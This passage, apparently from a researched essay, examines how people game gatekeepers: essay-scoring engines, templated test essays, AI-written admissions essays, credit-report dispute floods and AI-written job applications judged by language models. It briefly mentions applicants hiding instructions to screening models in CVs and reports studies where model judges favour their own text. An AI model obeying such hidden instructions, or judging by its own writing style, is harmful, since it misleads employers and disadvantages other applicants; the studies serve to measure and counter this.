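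The council has since extended the restriction, and since August 2026 nearly everyone has had to take the test at a test centre. Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* describes exceptions for people who live far from a centre and for some medical or disability cases. WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026) links the decision to reports of international services that help candidates cheat by exploiting weaknesses in the remote system.

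### Fooling an essay-scoring engine

Coaches can't easily predict an essay question, but they can learn what the marker rewards. That knowledge became more useful when computers started marking essays. ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, measures features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary, and combines them into a score meant to match a trained reader's.

In a 2001 experiment, before relying on the engine, ETS invited 27 people to try to fool it, including students, linguistics professors and its own specialists. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) summarise the experiment in *Stumping e-rater*. The writers received a description of how the engine worked, including the cue words it looked for, and wrote 63 essays, some meant to score too high and others too low. Two trained readers marked every essay without knowing what the writer had intended.

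Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, and the engine scored 20 of those at least a point above the human readers on a six-point scale. The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Of the 24 essays meant to score too low, only 10 did. The engine came within a point of a human reader on about 65% of these trick essays. ETS's *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* reports that it did so on 93% of ordinary essays from the same period, so agreement on ordinary essays was a poor guide to how the engine would handle manipulation.

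The writers had a description that coaches lack, but they got only one attempt at each essay and no feedback. A coach who could submit a hundred essays and see the scores might well have done better.

ETS no longer uses that version of e-rater. It has added filters for off-topic and repetitive essays, and repetitive essays now go straight to human readers. In 2008 it began using e-rater on the GRE to produce what *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) calls a check score, which is compared with a human reader's score, so anyone trying to fool the engine there also has to fool a person.

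Critics kept testing the engine itself. Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the BABEL Generator, a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features that scoring engines count. He says in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that such essays could get high scores from any of several engines. His *BABEL Generator* page lists e-rater's scores for 38 of them. Essays that argue an opinion and essays that criticise someone else's argument got almost identical scores, though the tasks call for different skills.

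ETS responded with a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes it. The detector is of limited use against real candidates, who can't run a nonsense generator in an exam room but can memorise essay templates sold by coaches.

### Memorised frames and the tests that look for them

A frame, or template, is a prepared essay with gaps for the topic. TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes*, by a test tutor, gives an example. If almost any proposal can be defended on health grounds, the student learns a polished sentence about physical condition and inserts the essay's topic. The same page quotes Perelman on ETS research finding that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. Perelman says ETS's researchers discussed this as a sign that coaching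 and gaming could influence e-rater. The gap alone doesn't show how much of it came from memorised text.

The best evidence on frames comes from the education company Pearson, whose English test, the PTE, helps decide university places and visas. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares each essay with the question and a list of known frames, then counts the words that match neither. The detector splits the frames into pieces so that it can recognise essays that combine several.

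The detector was trained on 213 essays and tested on 106 others. It caught 32 of the 55 that human markers had judged heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With so few essays, the true rate of wrongful flags could still be as high as about 6%. Human markers are also an imperfect standard. In a larger exercise, two markers agreed on whether an essay used a frame 77% of the time. Markers often gave a frame the benefit of the doubt the first time and became suspicious only after seeing it again, so they too needed knowledge from many essays.

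Coaches then adapted. Detection rates jumped with each new version of Pearson's detector and fell over the following months, though Pearson withheld the actual rates and dates. Social media influencers told followers that the algorithm had changed, and candidates moved to new frames. Samant and colleagues found these new frames in recent essays, which is evidence that rates did not fall simply because people had given up on frames. They now add frames from the web to the list and use software to find others automatically.

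Some coaching also improved. In online videos, coaches increasingly warned candidates that a frame alone wouldn't earn a high score, and that they must address the question, write more than single words in the gaps and avoid errors. A candidate who follows that advice is practising English. The detector seems to have made manipulation difficult enough that improving one's English became a competitive alternative, though Pearson has not published score data that would show whether candidates' English got better.

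Pearson also added human markers in August 2025. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* explains that a human marks content alongside the machine on seven of the 22 question types, and that if their marks differ, a second human decides. Only the machine marks pronunciation and fluency, which Pearson presents as protection against accent bias.

### Scoring essays that a language model wrote

Language models create a different problem for scoring engines because their essays are fluent and on topic. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions. Trained human readers and e-rater scored them all on the usual 0-to-6 scale.

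| Model that wrote the essays | Human readers' average | e-rater's average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

The engine gave every model a higher average than the readers did, and the gap was widest for the model that wrote worst. Hao (2026) explains in *AI-assisted Writing* that human writers with good grammar and organisation usually reason well too, so an engine can use those features as a proxy for reasoning. A language model produces good grammar and organisation whether or not its argument is good.

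Hao argues that scoring engines should give more weight to evidence and reasoning, and that software should screen for AI text before scoring. ETS's detectors are accurate on the models tested but need regular updating. The problem is most serious for unsupervised writing, which includes almost every application essay.

### Application essays

Private admissions consultants help applicants choose a story, comment on drafts and edit them. Discussing which experience to write about and pointing out a dull opening are honest help. Rewriting every paragraph is aggressive optimisation at best, and writing the essay is fraud where the university requires the applicant's own work. A full package can cost thousands of dollars. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such coaching goes mainly to affluent families, and that admissions readers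 can be suspicious of essays that seem too polished for the applicant.

Copying is the easiest abuse to detect. UCAS, the service that handles British university applications, compares personal statements with earlier ones and tells universities about close matches. As with asylum stories, this catches a consultant who recycles a statement but probably not one who has a language model reword it. In the GRE study, essays that a single model wrote on the same question were very similar in meaning but much less similar in wording.

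Real applicants' essays have changed in the same way. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the essays of 372,793 applicants before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, and controlled experiments showed that AI use can cause this pattern. Human raters still judged the later essays more creative, mainly because of the wording.

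Estimates of how many applicants use AI vary with the group and the measure. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that explicitly banned AI from 2023. They ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one such essay, including 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The detector flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, so it probably flags few human-written essays by mistake.

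People find it harder to identify AI-written essays. In an experiment with an equal mix of likely human and likely AI essays, five admissions officers rated how likely each was to come from AI. Given one essay of each kind, they would rate the AI essay as the more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written were human, according to GPTZero. Officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues controlled for writing quality and whether AI had written the essay. Some people who wrote their own essays are therefore penalised too.

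AI improved the average essay, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, but the people who used it were not admitted more often. After adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, or about 3.5 points for the typical user, who submitted 2.3 such essays. The admissions office ran no detection software, so the most likely explanation is that readers noticed the style and marked it down. Applicants who used AI may instead have been weaker in ways the study did not measure.

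A consultant would struggle to detect a penalty of that size. If a quarter of applicants get in, they would need roughly 1,200 clients who used AI and 1,200 who didn't to distinguish a 3.5-point gap from chance.

### Who gains from cheap help

The argument for AI in admissions is that it gives poorer applicants the help that richer ones buy. The essays that models write offer some support for this. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a program trained on real applications predicted that 74 to 90% of AI-written essays, depending on the model, came from people with college-educated parents. A similar program classified most of the essays as coming from private-school applicants, although 85% of the real applicants had attended public schools.

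Lee and colleagues looked at who uses the help and how they fare, in 81,663 applications to a selective American university. They treated applicants whose application fee the university had waived as poorer. In the 2024 admissions cycle, 22.7% of these applicants were in the group with the most AI-like text, compared with 18.7% of the others. For two applicants with the same grades and scores, text at the threshold of that group went with 22% lower odds of success for the poorer one and 11% for the other. (Success here includes a place on the waiting list.)

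Lee and colleagues read this as a heavier penalty on poorer applicants. The penalty is proportionally heavier because only about 12% of them succeeded, compared with 26% of the others, but both groups lose a little over two percentage points. The measure is rough, since essays from before ChatGPT already scored 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale where the top group starts at 0.13. The figures are associations, and other events in those years, including the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action, may also have affected admissions. Still, they give a reason to doubt that AI has closed the gap so far.

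Richer applicants have an advantage partly because they know how to use AI tools. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income students who are the first in their families to apply to college, describes the conflicting rules these students face in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026). One college welcomes AI as support for original ideas, others allow only proofreading, and the Common App, a shared application system, treats AI-generated content as fraud. Colleges seldom explain how they check for AI, so some students study its prose style to avoid sounding like it by accident.

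Detection could make this inequality worse. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned improper writing help of any kind, but a detector that looks for AI style won't flag an essay that a paid consultant wrote by hand. A university that relies on detectors would therefore punish applicants who used cheap AI ghostwriting but not those who paid more for a human ghostwriter.

Universities are also starting to use AI to read applications, and a committee of the US House of Representatives is investigating how AI affects admissions (Mitchell, 2026, *House committee investigating how AI affects college admissions*). In 2025, Virginia Tech began having an AI model score application essays alongside a human reader, with another person stepping in when the two scores differ widely. As on the GRE, the human reader limits what anyone can gain by tailoring an essay to the model.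 But applicants can now use a similar model to mark a draft fifty times before they submit it, which gives them some of the private practice that the European loan officers had. AI judges may also favour AI-written text, a bias that matters more in hiring.

A supervised writing test would avoid most of these problems, because neither a consultant nor a chatbot can help during the test. Universities would lose the personal story, which some of them value more than the prose, and applicants would have to pay another fee and make another trip to a test centre.

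## Credit repair firms and the flood of disputes

The three big American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold records on more than 200 million people, built from data that nearly 15,000 lenders and other companies send them. Federal law requires the bureaus to let people dispute mistakes in their records, so they can't withdraw the dispute procedure the way a test company can withdraw a test that coaches have learned to beat. Credit repair firms file disputes for people for a fee, and some also dispute entries that are true.

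### Thirty days to confirm an entry

*Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a section of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a credit bureau to investigate a dispute free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends relevant information in the meantime. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must tell the lender that supplied the entry. If the entry proves wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. Before Congress set the 30-day limit in 1996, a bureau only had to act within a reasonable time.

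The bureau therefore deletes an entry if the lender doesn't reply in time, even if the debt is real and the lender was slow or had lost the paperwork. Without this rule, a lender could keep a false debt on someone's record by ignoring the dispute. The bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate.

Bureaus and lenders handle much of the dispute process by computer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus, describes the e-OSCAR system in its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022). The system carries disputes to lenders and returns their replies. Each request contains a code for the type of dispute, some text and, since 2013, any documents the consumer sent.

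Few people check the results. According to ProPublica (2026), TransUnion had 171 workers in 2021 to respond to disputes covering 38 million entries. Had they looked at every entry themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

### Why it pays to dispute everything

A firm that gets someone else's debt removed from a client's record is helping honestly. A firm manipulates the record if it disputes every bad entry, true or false, in the hope that some lenders won't reply, because the record may improve even though the client is no more likely to repay the next loan. A client who blames identity theft for their own debt is committing fraud. The bureau may receive much the same letter in all three cases.

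Suppose a client has five genuine overdue debts, each recorded by all three bureaus. The firm can then dispute 15 entries. If lenders fail to confirm one entry in ten, the disputes will remove 1.5 entries on average, with a 79% chance of removing at least one. Filing is free, and a failed dispute leaves the record unchanged.

The law lets a bureau drop a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, for instance because the consumer gave too little information, but the bureau must notify the consumer within five business days and explain why. If the bureau instead deletes the disputed entry within three business days, it doesn't have to contact the lender. For a small debt, deletion may be the cheapest response.

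The bureau must also report the result to the consumer, so a firm usually finds out within weeks whether a dispute worked. Someone with one disputed debt learns very little from this, but a firm with hundreds of clients could learn which lenders often fail to reply in time. If one lender misses the deadline in 30% of disputes and another in 5%, 20 disputes with each would remove about six of the first lender's entries and one of the second's. The firm could compare the wording of its letters this way too.

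Nobody seems to have measured how much firms learn this way, and most are too small to learn much alone. The CFPB's 2022 report cites market research that counted as many as 46,000 credit repair businesses, most of them run by one person. But small operators can buy letters that others have already tried.

### From disputes to complaints

The CFPB also takes complaints from the public about financial companies and forwards them to the companies for a reply. On the online form, consumers identify the company and the type of problem, then describe what happened in their own words. A representative may file for someone else but must say so. The company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it needs longer. The credit bureaus have generally treated a complaint that an entry is wrong as a dispute, so a complaint gives a credit repair firm's client another chance at deletion, with a federal agency watching.

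According to the CFPB, complaints about credit reporting rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) gives monthly totals of about 70,000 for January 2023 and more than 460,000 for October 2025.

These figures count complaints, and one form can go to four companies, so a person who complains about a lender and all three bureaus counts four times. But the form has allowed this since 2017, so multiple counting can't explain the rise by itself.

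The CFPB blames the flood of complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that file on a person's behalf, and new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise credit scores. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) gives two innocent explanations, that more people now know they can complain and that people on tight budgets can't afford to overlook a wrongful charge.

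Differences between states give the CFPB's explanation some support. Based on state totals in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), Georgia had about 43 credit reporting complaints per 1,000 residents and Vermont had 1.5. Errors are unlikely to be nearly 30 times as common in Georgia, even if people there have more debts in dispute. Local credit repair firms and advice passed between friends are more plausible reasons for most of the gap.

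### Two million near-copies

The most detailed evidence of copying comes from Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026). It is the work of one blogger, who writes for people in fraud prevention and assumes from the start that the filers are cheats. But the blogger has published the full list of templates, and the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

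The blogger downloaded the 17.1 million complaints the CFPB had released up to late July 2026. Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, then analysed the 3.8 million that included the consumer's own account. It ignored differences in spacing and capitalisation but kept spelling mistakes. It found exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes that match only if two texts are the same. To find near-copies, it used MinHash, a quick way to pick out texts that probably share much of their wording, then checked the resulting 738,823 pairs and kept those at least 82% alike.

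About 1.7 million complaints were exact copies of at least one other, and about two million were identical or nearly identical to another. Exact copies made up 3.2% of the published accounts from 2015 and 59.3% of those from 2025.

These totals probably include some people who copied nobody. Someone who uses one form to complain about all three bureaus is likely to produce three identical accounts, and the blog's description of its method includes no step to remove them. This can't explain the 204 templates that each appear at least 1,000 times, which account for 886,847 complaints, or nearly a quarter of all published accounts. That is the safer figure for large-scale copying, though it covers only complaints from people who agreed to publish their accounts, and the rest may differ.

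### What a shared text proves

The most common template is a privacy notice that cites the credit reporting law. It appears 93,287 times, and 30,110 copies contain the same grammatical mistake. Thousands of TikTok videos featured it, and online shops sold it for 5 to 15 dollars. The copies clearly have a common source, but a consumer could have taken the text from a video without hiring anyone. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission also publish sample letters for consumers. In its 2022 report, the CFPB concluded that it was becoming harder to tell a credit repair firm's template from one that a consumer had found without contacting the consumer.

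A copied letter also doesn't prove that the disputed entry is correct. Two people with different errors on their records may send the same letter, just as two honest asylum seekers may use the same lawyer's paragraph on the law.

A copied story is more suspicious than copied legal language. More than 5,000 complaints from dozens of states use exactly the same literary prose to describe identity theft shattering the calm of an ordinary day. Some senders may have been real victims who liked the wording. But false claims of identity theft are especially tempting because the law has a separate four-day procedure for blocking entries that result from it. Another popular template cites that procedure.

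The blog argues that people use templates because they work. Companies closed 45.8% of template complaints with "non-monetary relief", which for a credit bureau usually means changing the record, compared with 20.6% of complaints in general. This comparison is weak, because the general figure seems to cover complaints of every kind. In 2025 companies gave such relief in 40% of credit reporting complaints, but in only 5% of those about bank accounts and 3% of those about mortgages. Template complaints may therefore lead to relief little more often than other recent complaints about credit records.

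Copying is even weaker evidence of AI use. The CFPB says that language models and AI agents help bad actors flood the system, but it has published no estimate of how many complaints they write. Thousands of copies with the same grammatical mistake suggest ordinary copying and pasting. As with asylum stories, a language model could vary the wording enough to hide the copying, but it could also help someone with poor written English explain a real error clearly.

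### An earlier attempt to filter complaints

The credit bureaus have tried rejecting complaints that looked like the work of credit repair firms. In 2020 and 2021, they stopped responding fully when they suspected, partly because the text resembled other complaints, that an undisclosed third party was involved. They reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 but in less than 2% in 2021.

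The CFPB called the bureaus' criteria speculative and noted that the law allows representatives to file. Its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) concluded that the filtering had failed and had harmed consumers. By then the bureaus had changed their approach. In 2022 TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Equifax reported none, though its letters to consumers suggested it was making changes about as often as the others.

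A relief rate that can rise from under 2% to nearly half in about a year must depend heavily on company policy, as well as on how many complaints deserve relief. Equifax's figure shows that companies also use the labels differently, as the CFPB acknowledged again in 2026.

The bureaus use templates too. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that they had sent some replies more than 1,000 times in nearly the same words.

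### What the CFPB changed in 2026

The CFPB took a much harsher view of the complaints after the change of administration in 2025. In 2026 it began to make them harder to file.

| Date | Change | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| February | Notices tell people to dispute an entry with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days | The bureaus' records of earlier disputes are inconsistent |
| February | People must attest that they are telling the truth | Dishonest filers can attest too |
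| By June | People who open an online account must confirm an email address and a mobile number | A firm can ask its clients to enter the codes |
| Planned in June | The form will check postal addresses | Real clients have real addresses |
| Announced in August | The CFPB will stop publishing consumers' accounts | Researchers lose the text as well |

National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the 45 days match the longest period a bureau has to investigate. The bureaus' trade group had asked for the first notice and for limits on complaints from one phone number or internet address. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center objected to such limits because people without broadband at home often complain from shared library computers.

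Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) calls the requirement to dispute first perhaps the most important change. The CFPB is also considering letting credit bureaus send back complaints from consumers who haven't met it. The legal case for the requirement is mixed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the CFPB to forward complaints from people who appear to have already disputed an entry, but it doesn't forbid others from complaining. Wu says that nothing in the law that created the CFPB requires people to go to a credit bureau first.

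Much would depend on whose records count. Since 2020, about 90% of people complaining about errors have said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the credit bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate was at least as high as the consumers' own. If a missing record were enough to send a complaint back, the same honest person could have a complaint considered by one bureau but not by another.

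The requirement may also move disputes from the CFPB to the bureaus instead of reducing them. A credit repair firm can still send a free dispute straight to the bureau, which then has 30 days to investigate. The CFPB would get fewer complaints, but the bureaus could have as much work, and the public wouldn't see the results.

The CFPB's decision to stop publishing consumers' accounts has a similar drawback, because outsiders won't be able to repeat the duplicate analysis on later complaints. The agency had been publishing many of these accounts beside the company's type of response, so anyone could look for wording that worked. Credit repair firms could have learned from one another's outcomes this way, though nobody has shown that they did. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the agency's stated reason for stopping was that the accounts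 give only one side. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* adds that consumer advocates fear the change will hide patterns of misconduct.

### Real errors and discouraged consumers

The National Consumer Law Center (2026) and other advocacy groups argue that the new warnings intimidate honest people. They point out that people see the warnings before filing a complaint about any product, including mortgages and debt collection. They argue that there are many complaints because errors are common and the bureaus handle disputes badly.

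Credit report errors are common. The CFPB cites a 2021 Consumer Reports survey in which 11% of people found mistakes in their account information. The agency thought this figure was probably too low because the survey included too many people from groups that tend to have fewer errors.

ProPublica describes a Colorado accountant, Rebecca Sheppard, whose record showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the entry twice, then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion sent a postcard saying it didn't believe the dispute came from her. The CFPB now requires people to dispute an entry before they complain, as Sheppard had done.

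Relief didn't keep up with complaints. The bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. That increase seems to weaken the advocates' case, but the CFPB's total intake, most of it about credit reporting, roughly doubled over the same period.

According to ProPublica's figures, Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to drop in the summer of 2025, and by October it was giving relief about half as often as before. Equifax had no similar drop. Days before the change of administration, it had agreed to a legally binding order from the CFPB to improve how it investigates disputes.

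The comparison with Equifax is useful because people often complain about the same entry to all three bureaus. If Experian and TransUnion had only become better at spotting false complaints, it would be odd that Equifax, the bureau under the closest supervision, had not done the same. Pressure from the regulator probably explains part of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, since Experian's rate seems to have been falling since 2022, before the administration changed. TransUnion says it now redirects poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel, where some people may get relief that doesn't appear in the public data. Experian says it investigates every legitimate complaint.

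Companies also returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One of the three big bureaus, which the CFPB doesn't name, accounted for more than 90% of them. The bureaus evidently apply very different standards to similar complaints.

Both sides are probably partly right. Templates and advice sold to many people explain much of the growth, and the bureaus also refuse some people whose records are plainly wrong. Neither side's main figure shows how many disputed entries were accurate. The figure for copied text doesn't show this for the reasons above, and the figure for relief doesn't because the law requires bureaus to delete even accurate entries if nobody can verify them.

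The CFPB could find out by drawing complaints at random, some copied and some not, and checking each disputed entry against the lender's records, much as the IRS uses random audits to measure errors on tax returns. There seems to be no published check like this. It would also show whether a shared text, phone number or internet address is good evidence of a false dispute. Until then, such signs are a better reason to look at a complaint closely than to send it back. Lenders and honest borrowers both have an interest in the answer. A lender that can't see an old default may make a loan the borrower can't repay, and bureaus that spend time on false disputes have less for real ones.

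## AI-written job and grant applications

Credit bureaus can recognise a copied letter by its repeated wording. But a chatbot can write a different letter for every job vacancy at almost no cost, and the employer may use another language model to read it.

### From the job advert to the shortlist

Large employers usually collect applications in a database and use software to narrow them down. Older systems search each CV for words from the job advert, or reject anyone who gives the wrong answer to a question such as whether they have a driving licence. Others turn the CV and the advert into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how close the two lists are. Employers have recently begun to give a language model the advert, the CV and a scoring guide, and ask it for a mark. A recruiter may then read only the applications with the highest marks.

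An applicant can paste the advert and an old CV into a general chatbot and ask for a better version. CV services do much the same using templates, and some estimate how well the result matches the advert. Automatic application tools search job boards, fill in the forms, write the letters and submit them, sometimes before the applicant has read the advert.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, cite a LinkedIn report that applications on its site rose by 45% in a year. They studied Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small remote jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023 the site introduced a button that writes the letter from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Only people with a membership costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and the membership also raised their monthly limit on applications from 6 to 100.

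Some applicants had probably automated their bidding before that. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined when applicants on the same site first opened the job description. In about 24% of applications, the applicant never opened it or did so only after applying, probably because software had collected the description through the site's programming interface. Such applications seem to have been at least as common before ChatGPT as after it.

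Some applicants also put instructions to the screening model in their CVs, in text that a human reader wouldn't notice. This is manipulation even if the applicant is well qualified, and an employer who finds it has a good reason to reject the application.

### Learning from results, or sharing the judge's habits

A service that applies for many people could learn which applications succeed. Suppose employers reply to 2% of applications with one style of letter and 3% with another. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,800 applications in each style. Few if any job seekers send that many, but a service with 100 clients who each send 100 applications would have enough. What the service learns might also apply to other employers that use the same screening software.

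To learn from outcomes, an application service would have to find out the results, which is difficult because most employers reject people by not replying. It might ask clients or get access to their email. Freelancer.com doesn't have this problem because it records every application and every hire on its site. No published study seems to have measured how much application services learn from outcomes.

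A general chatbot usually has no such results to learn from, but it can still have an advantage if it writes in a style that the judging model rates highly. In the simulated loan applications, GPT-5 missed the quirks of the lender's rule. When the gatekeeper is itself a language model, however, the chatbot may share its quirks. The applicant then gets the advantage without any probing, and may not know about it.

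### Models that prefer their own summaries

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed each CV's summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves, and had each of several models write a new one from the rest of the CV. Each model then saw its own summary and the human one for the same person, in random order, and chose the stronger.

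Models might prefer their own summaries because those summaries are better, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV. The five larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. Each figure is the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, though it is sometimes misquoted as the share of choices that went to the model's own. At 82 points, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

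Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none. Xu and colleagues also had paid judges compare some of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The three models in this check usually chose their own summary even when the judges preferred the human-written one. The preference generally weakened when the models only polished an existing summary, but most models still had it.

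The results between models were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's over its own. The large gap was between applicants with AI summaries and those without. An applicant who guesses which model the employer uses may therefore gain little over rivals who use a different one.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each shortlist had four places for ten applications, two from each of five people. One of each person's applications had a summary written by a human, and the other had a summary written by the judging model. Without bias, each kind would fill two places on average. Applications with the model's summaries were 23 to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such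 as sales and accounting.

These numbers probably overstate the advantage in real hiring. Real candidates have different backgrounds, whereas two applications containing the same facts differ in almost nothing but style. In the main test, the model saw only the two summaries, without a job advert or the rest of the CV.

Earlier research suggested that models favour their own text partly because they can recognise it, so Xu and colleagues tried two remedies aimed at recognition. In the first, they told the judging model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two very small models as judges and took the majority vote.

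| Judge | Preference for its own summaries, in points | After the instruction | With two small models voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote reduced the preference more, but an employer would need to check separately that the panel still picks the stronger applicant. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would cut the preference in half, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o, so much of the improvement could come from adding votes that have little to do with the candidates.

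### Eleven writers and nine judges

If most applicants use AI, which model they choose may matter more than whether they use AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this with cover letters in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They chose 50 real CVs for each of ten real job adverts, 25 that matched the advert closely and 25 that matched it moderately well. Each of eleven models wrote a letter for every candidate. Nine of the models then marked the applications out of ten, seeing the CV alone, the letter alone or both. Each judge marked every application four times, for a total of 414,000 marks.

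When the judges saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama 3.1, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. For comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderate ones on their CVs alone.

The differences between writers shrank when the judges could also see the CV. The best writers were then only 0.12 points above average, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.44 above average to 0.05 below. Judges' preference for their own letters became relatively more important, but it was small and uneven, at 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and essentially zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. This supports the suspicion that Xu and colleagues' test exaggerated the effect by showing the judges so little.

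Even small differences can change who gets an interview. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used Llama 3.1 and the moderate ones used DeepSeek V3.2, the difference between the writing models pushed about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates out of the top 25, averaged over the judges. About two more would have fallen out of the top 25 even if everyone had used the same model, because adding a letter reshuffles candidates whose marks are close.

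To find the cause, Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of each letter, including length, readability, emotional tone and closeness in meaning to the job advert, and estimated how much each judge rewarded them. All nine judges rewarded closeness to the advert, which carried nearly three times the weight of the next feature, readability. GPT-4o-mini wrote the letters that matched the adverts most closely, which helps explain why it did so well on letters alone despite being an older model.

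The measured features predicted the marks almost as well as knowing which model had written the letter, so Pagan and colleagues conclude that little of the bias comes from a hidden "writer fingerprint". That conclusion seems a little strong, because features that differ consistently between models also help to identify the model. The test therefore can't fully separate a preference for a style from recognition of the model that wrote it.

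The result is useful to an intermediary either way. A CV service could raise marks by making each letter follow the advert closely, even with no outcome data and no knowledge of the employer's model. The search optimisers' best-supported advice was similar, to write titles and paragraphs that match people's questions. Tailoring a letter this way is honest help if everything in it is true, but a close match tells the employer little about the candidate, since the same software can produce one for everyone.

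Pagan and colleagues worry that people who can't pay for AI will have to run small models on their own computers, and those models did worst. That seems unlikely to be common while companies offer free versions of their chatbots. People who write their own letters may be at a greater disadvantage, but this study didn't include any letters written by people.

### What a tailored letter used to be worth

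A cover letter was useful partly because it took effort. Someone who had read the advert and was suited to the job would think it worth writing a letter about that job, while someone applying everywhere would send the same text each time. Economists call this a signal, meaning an action that reveals something about people because it is harder for some of them than for others.

Galdin and Silbert collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade how closely about 1.6 million of the cover letters responded to the job description, and gave no credit to letters that applicants had copied from another application. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the description and writing the letter. Those who spent longer wrote better-tailored letters and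 were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| An application's chance of winning the job (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of jobs filled (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |

(A "better" letter is one standard deviation more tailored. The last row compares the period before ChatGPT with jobs advertised from late March 2024.)

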